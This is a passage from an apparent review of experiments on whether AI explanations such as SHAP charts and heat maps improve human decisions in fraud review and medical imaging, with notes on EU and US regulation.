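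A convincing chart could do harm if it makes reviewers more willing to confirm false alerts. Explanations also take time to read. If each one takes ten seconds, an analyst who reviews 250 payments a day spends about 42 minutes reading them. If they save 25 seconds on each clear case and nothing on the others, they save time overall only when more than 40% of cases are clear.

Explanations also seem to add work for reviewers in cybersecurity, a related field. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes Raghvendra Singh's interviews with 32 security professionals. They had fewer alerts than before, but each came with dense supporting information, and Singh calls the work of interpreting it "explanation load". The article is a summary that AI wrote and university staff edited, and it includes no time measurements, so it is only weak evidence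 about fraud teams.

### How both arguments can be right

The argument that explanations add nothing assumes a reviewer who uses every input well and has no other information. Few reviewers are like that.

An analyst with less than a minute for each payment can't examine hundreds of inputs. An explanation that points to the three most important ones can help the analyst use more of the evidence already in the file. A heat map that leads a tired reader to a small lesion would do the same. The benefit should be largest when there are many inputs and little time. But an explanation could make the review worse if the model ignored the important detail, because the analyst may look only where the explanation points.

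Explanations also help reviewers combine the score with evidence that the model doesn't have. Suppose the customer rang yesterday to say she had bought a new phone, and the bank recorded the call in notes that the model can't read. The analyst can't judge from the score of 0.40 alone how much the call matters. If the explanation attributes most of the score to the new device, the call removes the main reason for the alert, but it is almost irrelevant if most of the score comes from the delivery address.

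The value of an explanation depends on who reads it and how much other information and time they have. A student who has plenty of time and sees only the five inputs the model used has little to gain, which fits Weerts and colleagues' finding that SHAP made no significant difference for student participants. An experienced analyst who can read the customer's notes could gain more, so an experiment needs to give its reviewers the information they would have at work.

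The argument applies only partly to similar past cases, because their outcomes are evidence about whether the alert is correct. These cases will help most if some of the outcomes arrived after the bank last trained the model.

### Helping with a decision and recording the reasons for it

An explanation can also become part of the record investigators have to keep. Singh's interviewees considered both whether the AI was correct and whether a decision would stand up to regulators, lawyers and auditors.

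The reasons for the alert and the reasons for the decision are often different. The model may flag an order because of a new device and a high amount, while the analyst rejects it because the cardholder said on the phone that she didn't place it. The chart shows why the model flagged the order, but only the analyst can explain the rejection. If the software automatically copies the chart into the "reason" field, the file will look complete even if the analyst didn't think about the case. Prose written by a language model would have the same problem and sound more like a person's reasoning.

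A bank or hospital would do better to store the model's explanation and the reviewer's reason in separate records. The first would contain the score, inputs, explanation and model version, and the second would contain the reviewer's own reason in a sentence or two. An explanation that doesn't improve decisions can still be worth keeping in the first record, for example to find out later why a model flagged so many customers from one town. But it doesn't need to be on the reviewer's screen, where reading it takes time.

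### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing someone's bank account would probably have such an effect, but declining one small purchase might not. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. The regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of the last. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

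Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the review is real. European data protection regulators say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. A team that confirms nearly every alert without examining it could therefore fail to satisfy the law.

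The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The same court ruled in 2025 that a mathematical formula is not enough, and suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual and has the drawback already described when the person is a thief. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

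Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but does not require an explanation with each alert.

These duties will apply to much medical software but to little fraud detection. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank that used its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan would probably be assessing creditworthiness, so the exclusion would not cover that use.

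The duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission can also limit the Act's application where a sector's rules already contain equivalent requirements, so the final duties for medical software could still change. The amendment also softened a more general duty. Companies that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

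### The grounds in a suspicious activity report

In money-laundering work, the analyst has to give reasons to the authorities rather than to the customer. The US Treasury's FinCEN asks banks to describe who carried out the suspicious activity, what they did, when and where it happened, why it is suspicious and how it worked. For the café in the earlier example, the bank would list the nine deposits with their dates and branches and explain why they do not fit the café's normal takings.

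A feature attribution could point the investigator to the deposits, but "number of cash deposits: +0.20" would not help a police officer much if they had never seen the model. The officer needs facts they can check against other records. The bank must also keep the report secret from the customer, so the customer never sees the grounds for it, despite having the most reason to dispute them.

### American rules for clinical software

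In the United States, explanations can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets this criterion.

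Most of the medical alerts covered so far would not qualify, however good their explanations. Mammography and colonoscopy systems fail another of the criteria because they analyse medical images. The FDA also lists sepsis alarms and alerts based on hourly vital signs as devices, partly because a clinician who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The agency says automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something because no alert appeared, gets worse under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

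FDA's new guidance is somewhat more relaxed than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), developers now need only summarize the general approach, in enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. FDA also wants them to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available.

This requires much more than a feature attribution, as one of the agency's examples shows. A program reads patients' records, including their latest mammogram reports, and suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its suggestions. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because doctors can't see which information it took from the record, whether the training and test data were independent and representative, or which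 variables most influenced the recommendation. A SHAP chart would show the most influential variables and perhaps some of the information taken from the record, but doctors still wouldn't know whether the program had been tested on patients like theirs.

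## Experiments on explanations in fraud review

To find out whether an explanation helps an analyst, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it while keeping everything else on the screen, including the model's score, the same. If they compare against decisions made without the model instead, any improvement might come from the score. Few experiments in fraud review isolate the explanation this way.

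### Students and simplified alerts

Weerts and colleagues tested SHAP on 159 people, mostly students, using tasks that need no training in fraud. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged alerts from a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model had flagged every case as positive, so the students, like fraud analysts, had to work out which alerts were right. They saw the model's score and five facts about the person. Each student judged ten alerts twice, first without a SHAP chart and then with one.

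The students were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. On a separate set of alerts, students reported almost the same mental effort with SHAP as without it.

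This is stronger evidence than most null results, but it comes from only ten alerts, and an explanation has little to highlight among five facts. Students may also have stuck to the answer they had just given. In a second experiment, 57 people, mainly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades from 13 facts. Each person saw SHAP on one set of alerts and not on another, so nobody judged the same alert twice.

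In the second experiment, SHAP again made no significant difference, but the result is much less precise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.13 times as high with SHAP, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.6. That range includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

The SHAP charts did change the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants who saw no chart mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw one. Similar shifts appeared in five of the 14 alerts. In one of them, more people mentioned paid maths classes when they saw the chart, although its bar for those classes was close to zero. A chart can therefore draw attention even to a detail the model barely used.

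Noticing more facts may not improve a judgment that already takes the score into account. The score is based partly on the pupil's absences, so a participant who becomes more confident in the alert after seeing the bar for absences is counting the same evidence twice. In group reports after the first experiment, students cited the score more often than anything except the facts of the case. If the chart looked wrong to them, they typically adjusted the score up or down. Weerts and colleagues worry about this reliance on the score because many models' raw scores are not true probabilities.

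### Professional analysts and a half-fraudulent queue

Jesus and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on real past payments from the online merchant's review band. They compared data alone, data with the score, and data with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, the tree version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest effects, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

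| Information on screen | Payments | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

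Half of the payments the researchers chose were fraudulent, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Analysts who saw the score worked faster, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than guessing. This drop was significant only at the 10% level that Jesus and colleagues used, which is looser than the usual 5%.

Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the three explainers tested differed significantly from the score alone. SHAP came closest to a significant difference. If SHAP made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 6% of the time in a single comparison, or roughly 20% after allowing for the three explainers. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this experiment as having found a statistically significant gain from explanations, which its tests do not support.

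The methods also produced quite different explanations for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than two of their six inputs. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, perhaps because a reason that appears on nearly every payment does little to help them tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

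### Measuring mistakes in money

Accuracy treats a missed fraud on a $2,000 laptop as no worse than a wrongly blocked $20 order. In a second experiment at the same merchant, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. Write *M* for the total value of the frauds that analysts approve, *W* for the total value of the honest payments they block, and *H* for the total value of all honest payments. Then:

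regret = 100% × [α*M* + (β + δλ)*W*] / [(1 + λ)*H*]

Here α is the cost of a missed fraud as a multiple of the payment, β is the chance that a wrongful block loses the sale, δ is the chance that it loses the customer, and λ is the customer's expected future worth as a multiple of the payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues' cost estimates for this merchant, described earlier, give α = 3 and β + δλ = 0.8. Since λ is 3, an honest payment and the customer's expected future sales are together worth four times the payment.

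Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth $34,000 to the merchant. If the analyst misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 honest customers, the merchant loses $2,400 on the frauds and $800 on the customers. The regret, which is the total loss divided by the value of perfect decisions, is 9.4%. Approving everything would give a regret of 13%, and rejecting everything would give 20%.

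The ranking is different when measured by accuracy. The analyst decides 82 payments correctly, while approving every payment would give 85 correct decisions. No group of decisions in the experiment reached 85% accuracy, so a merchant that looked only at accuracy would conclude that it should dismiss its analysts and accept every order in the review band.

### Seven versions of the screen

The same three analysts reviewed 500 payments they had not seen before in each of seven versions of the experiment. Fifteen percent of the payments were fraudulent, the same share as in the merchant's real queue. The analysts could escalate a payment instead of deciding.

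Two of the versions used placebo explanations, which looked like real ones but were not meant to help. One listed model inputs picked at random. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. If real explanations and placebos have the same effect, it probably comes from having an extra panel on the screen rather than from the panel's contents.

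| Information on screen | Regret | Seconds per payment | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
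| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

None of the differences in regret is statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret under other cost assumptions, including that a missed fraud costs from one to six times the payment, and still found no significant difference.

Adding the score made the analysts 28 seconds faster and raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. They blocked fewer honest customers but caught no more frauds. Regret hardly changed, because wrongly blocking a customer costs less than missing a fraud. Adding an explanation then slowed the analysts by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. They were also six seconds slower with LIME, but that difference could be due to chance.

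Each escalation apparently added ten minutes. Excluding that time, the analysts took about 44 seconds per payment with data alone and 38 with the score, so most of the time the score saved came from fewer escalations. Each explanation, real or placebo, then added 4 to 15 seconds. The merchant reviews 600 to 860 payments a day, so the full 16-second delay with TreeSHAP would add roughly three to four hours of staff time a day.

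Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds in all five versions with an explanation than with the score alone. They caught about 37% across those five versions combined and 49% with the score alone. None of the real explanations differed significantly from the score alone, but each version contained only about 75 frauds. Chance would produce a combined gap that large about 5% of the time. This combined comparison was not planned in advance, so it is weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it does not suggest that they help analysts catch more fraud.

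The same fall in sensitivity occurred with placebos, so misleading reasons are unlikely to be the main cause. The extra panel may have distracted the analysts. They may also have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on, since they approved 81% with the score alone and 86% with the placebos, which came last.

### Confidence without better decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence. They chose the highest rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of payments when they saw only the data and 24% when they also saw the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the increases for the last two were statistically significant.

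With LIME, analysts were sure about roughly 180 of 500 payments instead of 120, but they got only about five more right. Their regret was also the highest, although that could be chance. A merchant that chose an explanation based on analysts' reported confidence would have chosen LIME.

With the placebo explanations, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone. They rated the information's quality lower than when they had only the data, even though the same data was still on the screen. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but they made no better decisions with the sensible ones.

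The placebo results also help rule out practice as the reason for the rise in confidence. Amarasinghe and colleagues added information in stages, so analysts could have become surer because they had reviewed more payments. If so, their confidence should have stayed high in the placebo versions at the end, but it did not.

Analysts were more confident when they had real explanations, but they did not escalate significantly fewer cases, so the extra confidence did not noticeably reduce senior analysts' work either.

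### Why the two studies of analysts disagree

The two experiments had mostly similar results for explanations, and neither found a significant gain over the score alone. Their results differed mainly for the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues and raised it by almost 6 points in the later one.

The share of fraud can change how the versions rank on accuracy even if the analysts behave the same way. With the sensitivities and false positive rates that Jesus and colleagues measured, accuracy on a queue with 15% fraud would be 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78–80% with explanations. The explanations would overtake data alone because their low false positive rates matter more when most payments are honest. The score would still come last, so the share of fraud cannot explain why it helped in the later experiment.

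The change of measure cannot explain it either, because Amarasinghe and colleagues reported accuracy as well as regret. The scoring of escalations also doesn't explain it. The researchers counted escalated payments as correct, which raised accuracy most for the version with data alone, because analysts escalated more often there. Without those payments, accuracy was about 75% with data alone and 82% with the score, a slightly larger gap than before.

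A more likely reason is that resampling changed what the score meant. Raising the share of fraud from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud at any given score by 5.7, so a score that normally means a 15% chance of fraud means a 50% chance in the artificial queue. Analysts who relied on their past experience with the scores would approve too many fraudulent payments. This would explain the fall in sensitivity from 36% to 25%, but not the rise in false positives. Each of those versions had only 200 payments, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

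The later experiment is the better guide to live work because it included more payments, a realistic share of fraud and the option to escalate. Its finding that the score saves time is better supported than its finding on accuracy, because the earlier experiment also found a time saving.

### What three analysts can show

Both experiments used the same three analysts, who were the merchant's entire team for this work. The researchers randomly assigned payments to versions but could not do the same with analysts, so the results do not show whether a new recruit would gain more than an expert. The analysts differed considerably in speed, but adjusting for this statistically did not change the main findings on speed.

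The fixed order of the versions is a bigger problem. Analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then explanations, so the effect of each addition can't be separated from the effects of practice and boredom. Of the explanations in the later experiment, analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the end, which would make reviews with TreeSHAP look slower than they would be after a month of use.

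The experiment itself may also account for some of the extra time. At least some analysts seem to have checked the values in the explanations against the payment data, which they might not do at work. The analysts also received no feedback that could have taught them which explanations to trust.

All three explanations were feature attributions in the same format, for payments on which the model's prediction was uncertain. Results could differ for other types of explanation, such as similar past cases or counterfactuals, and for clearer alerts.

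A better experiment would randomly select which payments are shown with an explanation. It would need about 390 frauds with explanations and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 49% to 59%. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, analysts would have to review about 5,200 payments, which would take about 74 hours at 51 seconds each. That is about 25 hours for each of the merchant's three analysts, which seems reasonable for a company considering an explanation on every alert.

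### What the analysts asked for

In interviews after the experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the three analysts had used the explanations differently. One treated them as pointers to parts of the data, depending on how well they fitted past experience. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, which made reviewing faster. The third carefully read and checked each one, but expected to speed up if the explanations proved trustworthy.

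The analysts wanted explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the data and their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments. A bar chart doesn't show this, so an analyst has to build trust by remembering hundreds of cases.

One analyst also suggested putting all the important details in a single window to avoid scrolling. This layout would use the attributions to arrange the evidence instead of adding another panel to read, and it could save time even for an analyst who is not interested in why the model gave its score.

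Some support for this idea comes from computer security, where analysts review alerts about possible network intrusions. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested software that directs people to the relevant details of an alert. Accuracy rose from 65.4% without guidance to 86.5% with one-time guidance, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Much of the improvement came from false alerts, which nobody recognised without guidance and about half the participants recognised with it. But an iterative version of the guidance left accuracy at 65.4%, and the percentages imply that there were only about 13 participants. The idea still needs a proper test in fraud review.

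### More people, the same result

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested Shapley-value explanations in a production-grade fraud-detection system with a larger group of 37 participants, including professional analysts. Across five datasets and 3,735 recorded interactions, the explanations consistently raised confidence but did not improve performance. The earlier gap between confidence and performance is therefore much less likely to have been peculiar to three people at one merchant. The experiment does not show how other kinds of explanation would perform.

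The lack of improvement may be because the model and the analysts rely on the same signals. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to check this by estimating how much an explanation could improve decisions if people used it as well as possible. In its analysis of earlier experiments, explanations helped people detect deception but did little for people judging whether a review was positive, because they added little new information. A bank could make a similar estimate from past decisions before taking up analysts' time with an experiment.

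### Ratings are easier to collect

Other recent studies measure what people think of explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals rated SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions at 4.3 out of 5 on average. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) describes an experiment that uses written scenarios to measure trust in the model's output. The fraud experiments suggest that high ratings or greater trust would not be enough to show that decisions improve.

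*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) comes closer to normal work. Three analysts spent a month using a system that finds money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. The system also writes a short narrative explaining why each alert is suspicious. The analysts said that the narratives made triage less tiring and drew their attention to warning signs they did not normally monitor. The yield of the alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, but the bank changed the detection model at the same time, so the increase does not show what the narratives contributed. If yield means the share of alerts that analysts confirmed, persuasive narratives could have raised it even if the alerts were no better.

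### A preference for paths

Money laundering may need a different kind of explanation because suspicion often depends on how several transactions fit together. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large bar for a payment's value on an explanation chart could equally reflect a rich customer's legitimate transfer, a theft or an attempt to disguise where money came from. The paper's alternative is a written account that moves from a general type of suspicious behaviour, through narrower types, to specific signs in the transaction.

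In one experiment, 24 professionals from anti-money-laundering and related fields looked at two suspicious cryptocurrency cases. Each person saw a feature-based and a path-based explanation of the same alert and rated both for qualities such as trustworthiness, usefulness and clarity. In both cases, the path-based explanation scored higher on all six qualities that had reported results. The professionals also said that the feature-based explanation left them to work out the suspected behaviour from a list of separate facts.

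The professionals' preference for the path-based explanation is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Na and colleagues give no average ratings, and some of their p-values do not match the test statistics beside them. For example, one p-value reported as below 0.001 should be about 0.03. They also asked whether people intended to accept the system but do not report the answers. The path-based explanation also differed in being written in prose and including expert knowledge and context, so the professionals may have liked the extra information more than the path.

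None of the participants had to decide whether an alert was right. A clear story about how criminals might have moved the money could help an investigator recognise laundering, but it could also make innocent transfers look criminal. To distinguish these effects, an experiment would have to include false alerts and count how often people confirm them with each type of explanation.

People can also undervalue explanations that help them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a lending experiment in which participants undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate. A bank that relied on its analysts' preferences could therefore reject useful explanations as well as adopt useless ones.

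## Experiments on explanations in medical diagnosis

An explanation can make a doctor more willing to accept an AI's advice, which helps if the advice is right and does harm if it is wrong. To measure both effects, researchers often include some advice they know is wrong in their experiments.

### Measuring automation bias

The simplest way to look for automation bias is to compare people's accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. A large gap suggests that they are following the AI, but part of the gap may arise because the cases the AI gets wrong are also harder for people.

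A better method records each person's answer before and after the advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 cases, and a reader ends up agreeing with it on 11 of them. Before seeing the advice, the reader had given the same wrong answer on 5 of the 20 and the right answer on the other 15. The reader therefore agreed with wrong advice 55% of the time, but switched to it in only 6 of the 15 cases (40%) where the first answer was right.

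Published figures use different measures. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with residents (doctors in specialist training), counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that measure, this reader would have shown it 11 times. A Milan experiment looked at changed decisions and found that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

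A reader who ignores the AI shows no automation bias but also rejects good advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors, 20 of which used novices. Doctors know far more about the task than novices do, so the experiments below are a better guide to medical work.

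### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and made it appear to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

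| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But they saw a suggestion every time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated those mammograms without one, and some of their errors may have had nothing to do with the AI.

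*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 both times. These are small numbers, but experience seems to make readers less likely to accept the AI's false alarms.

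AI may lead even experienced readers to overlook cancers that it misses. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then reread them six weeks later with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

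An experienced reader can examine a false mark and dismiss it. When the software misses a cancer, the reader has to find it unprompted, while the lack of a mark suggests that there is nothing to find. An explanation can't help much in this case, because the software has no suspicious area to explain.

However, another result does not look like automation bias. Readers who trusted the software should have raised more false alarms on the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, but specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. The readers may have treated the software's marks as a complete list and dropped their own suspicions about other areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when working alone, but only two did with AI. The readers may also have become more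 reluctant to recall patients in the second round for some other reason, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers probably looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless.

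The fall would also matter less in ordinary screening, because good software should miss a smaller share of cancers than the 14 of 40 missed in the experiment. Correct marks also help radiologists. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, AI made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

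### Explanations from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people notice that the AI is wrong, which none of the experiments above did, in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

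Each clinician saw some predictions from an accurate model and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray. For the biased predictions, the heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

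| AI predictions | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could easily be chance. Clinicians who saw a heat map over the wrong part of the image mostly did not conclude that the prediction was wrong. They were not radiologists, so many may not have known what a sensible heat map looks like.

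If the differences in the table are real, explanations would still be worth having. Without explanations, the gains from accurate predictions outweigh the losses from biased ones only if fewer than about 20% of predictions are biased. With explanations, the limit is about 33%. A hospital would need to know whether its share of biased predictions is below the limit, and the clinicians in this experiment could not tell from the heat maps.

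### Boxes, typical images and confidence

An experiment in 2022 with 220 American physicians compared two kinds of explanation. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers presented as an AI system, although radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians received local explanations, which are about the particular case. They saw boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others received global explanations, which are about how the system works in general. They saw a typical image of the suggested disease and were told that the system had found it similar to the patient's X-ray.

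| | Boxes | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The physicians did better with boxes than with the other explanation when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two explanations could have been due to chance. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, treating faster agreement as a sign of trust without checking. Boxes increased this trust about as much when the advice was wrong as when it was right.

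Overall, physicians who saw boxes were right on 76% of X-rays, and those who saw typical images were right on 71%. The advice was right on 75%, so the physicians who saw boxes did about as well as they would have by always accepting it. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the boxes improved accuracy or the typical images reduced it.

The physicians did not notice the effect on their own work. With either explanation, they rated the advice about equally useful and were about equally confident in their diagnoses. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped other doctors only if it reported high confidence.

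In an experiment by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and an explanation that pointed out features dermatologists themselves look for. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations made them more confident and more trusting of the AI, but not significantly more accurate. Fraud analysts at the online merchant also became more confident without making better decisions.

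People can become more confident in a diagnosis after seeing an AI's output without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their answers after seeing an AI's output. Their reasons for changing a mammogram's rating varied, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

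### Do heat maps mark the right place?

Radiologists drew the ChestAId boxes, so the boxes were probably better placed than a real system's would be. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested real heat maps by comparing them with outlines radiologists had drawn around the disease on chest X-rays.

One of their measures was overlap, the area inside both the heat map and the outline divided by the area inside at least one of them. If the outline of a lesion encloses 100 squares of a grid, the heat map covers 150 and they share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 200, or 25%. A simpler measure is whether the hottest point of the heat map lies inside the outline.

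All seven heat-map methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, which a tired reader is most likely to need help with. A doctor who judges the AI by its heat map could therefore reject a correct prediction because the colours are in the wrong place.

When a heat map overlaps little with the lesion, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may have used something outside the lesion. Doctors can't tell which from the image alone.

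Even a well-placed mark lets a doctor check only part of the model's work. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) used one kind of explanation to check whether an AI had found the right tumours, but could not use it to check how the AI had staged the cancer.

### Where explanations did improve decisions

The best evidence for heat maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 American radiologists to see either an AI's score alone or the score with a heat map, and asked them to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Because both groups saw the score, the experiment isolates the effect of the explanation, which few medical experiments do.

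Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heat maps (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.1 to 8.3 points). Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 32% to 23%. Reading took 10 to 11 seconds per image in both groups.

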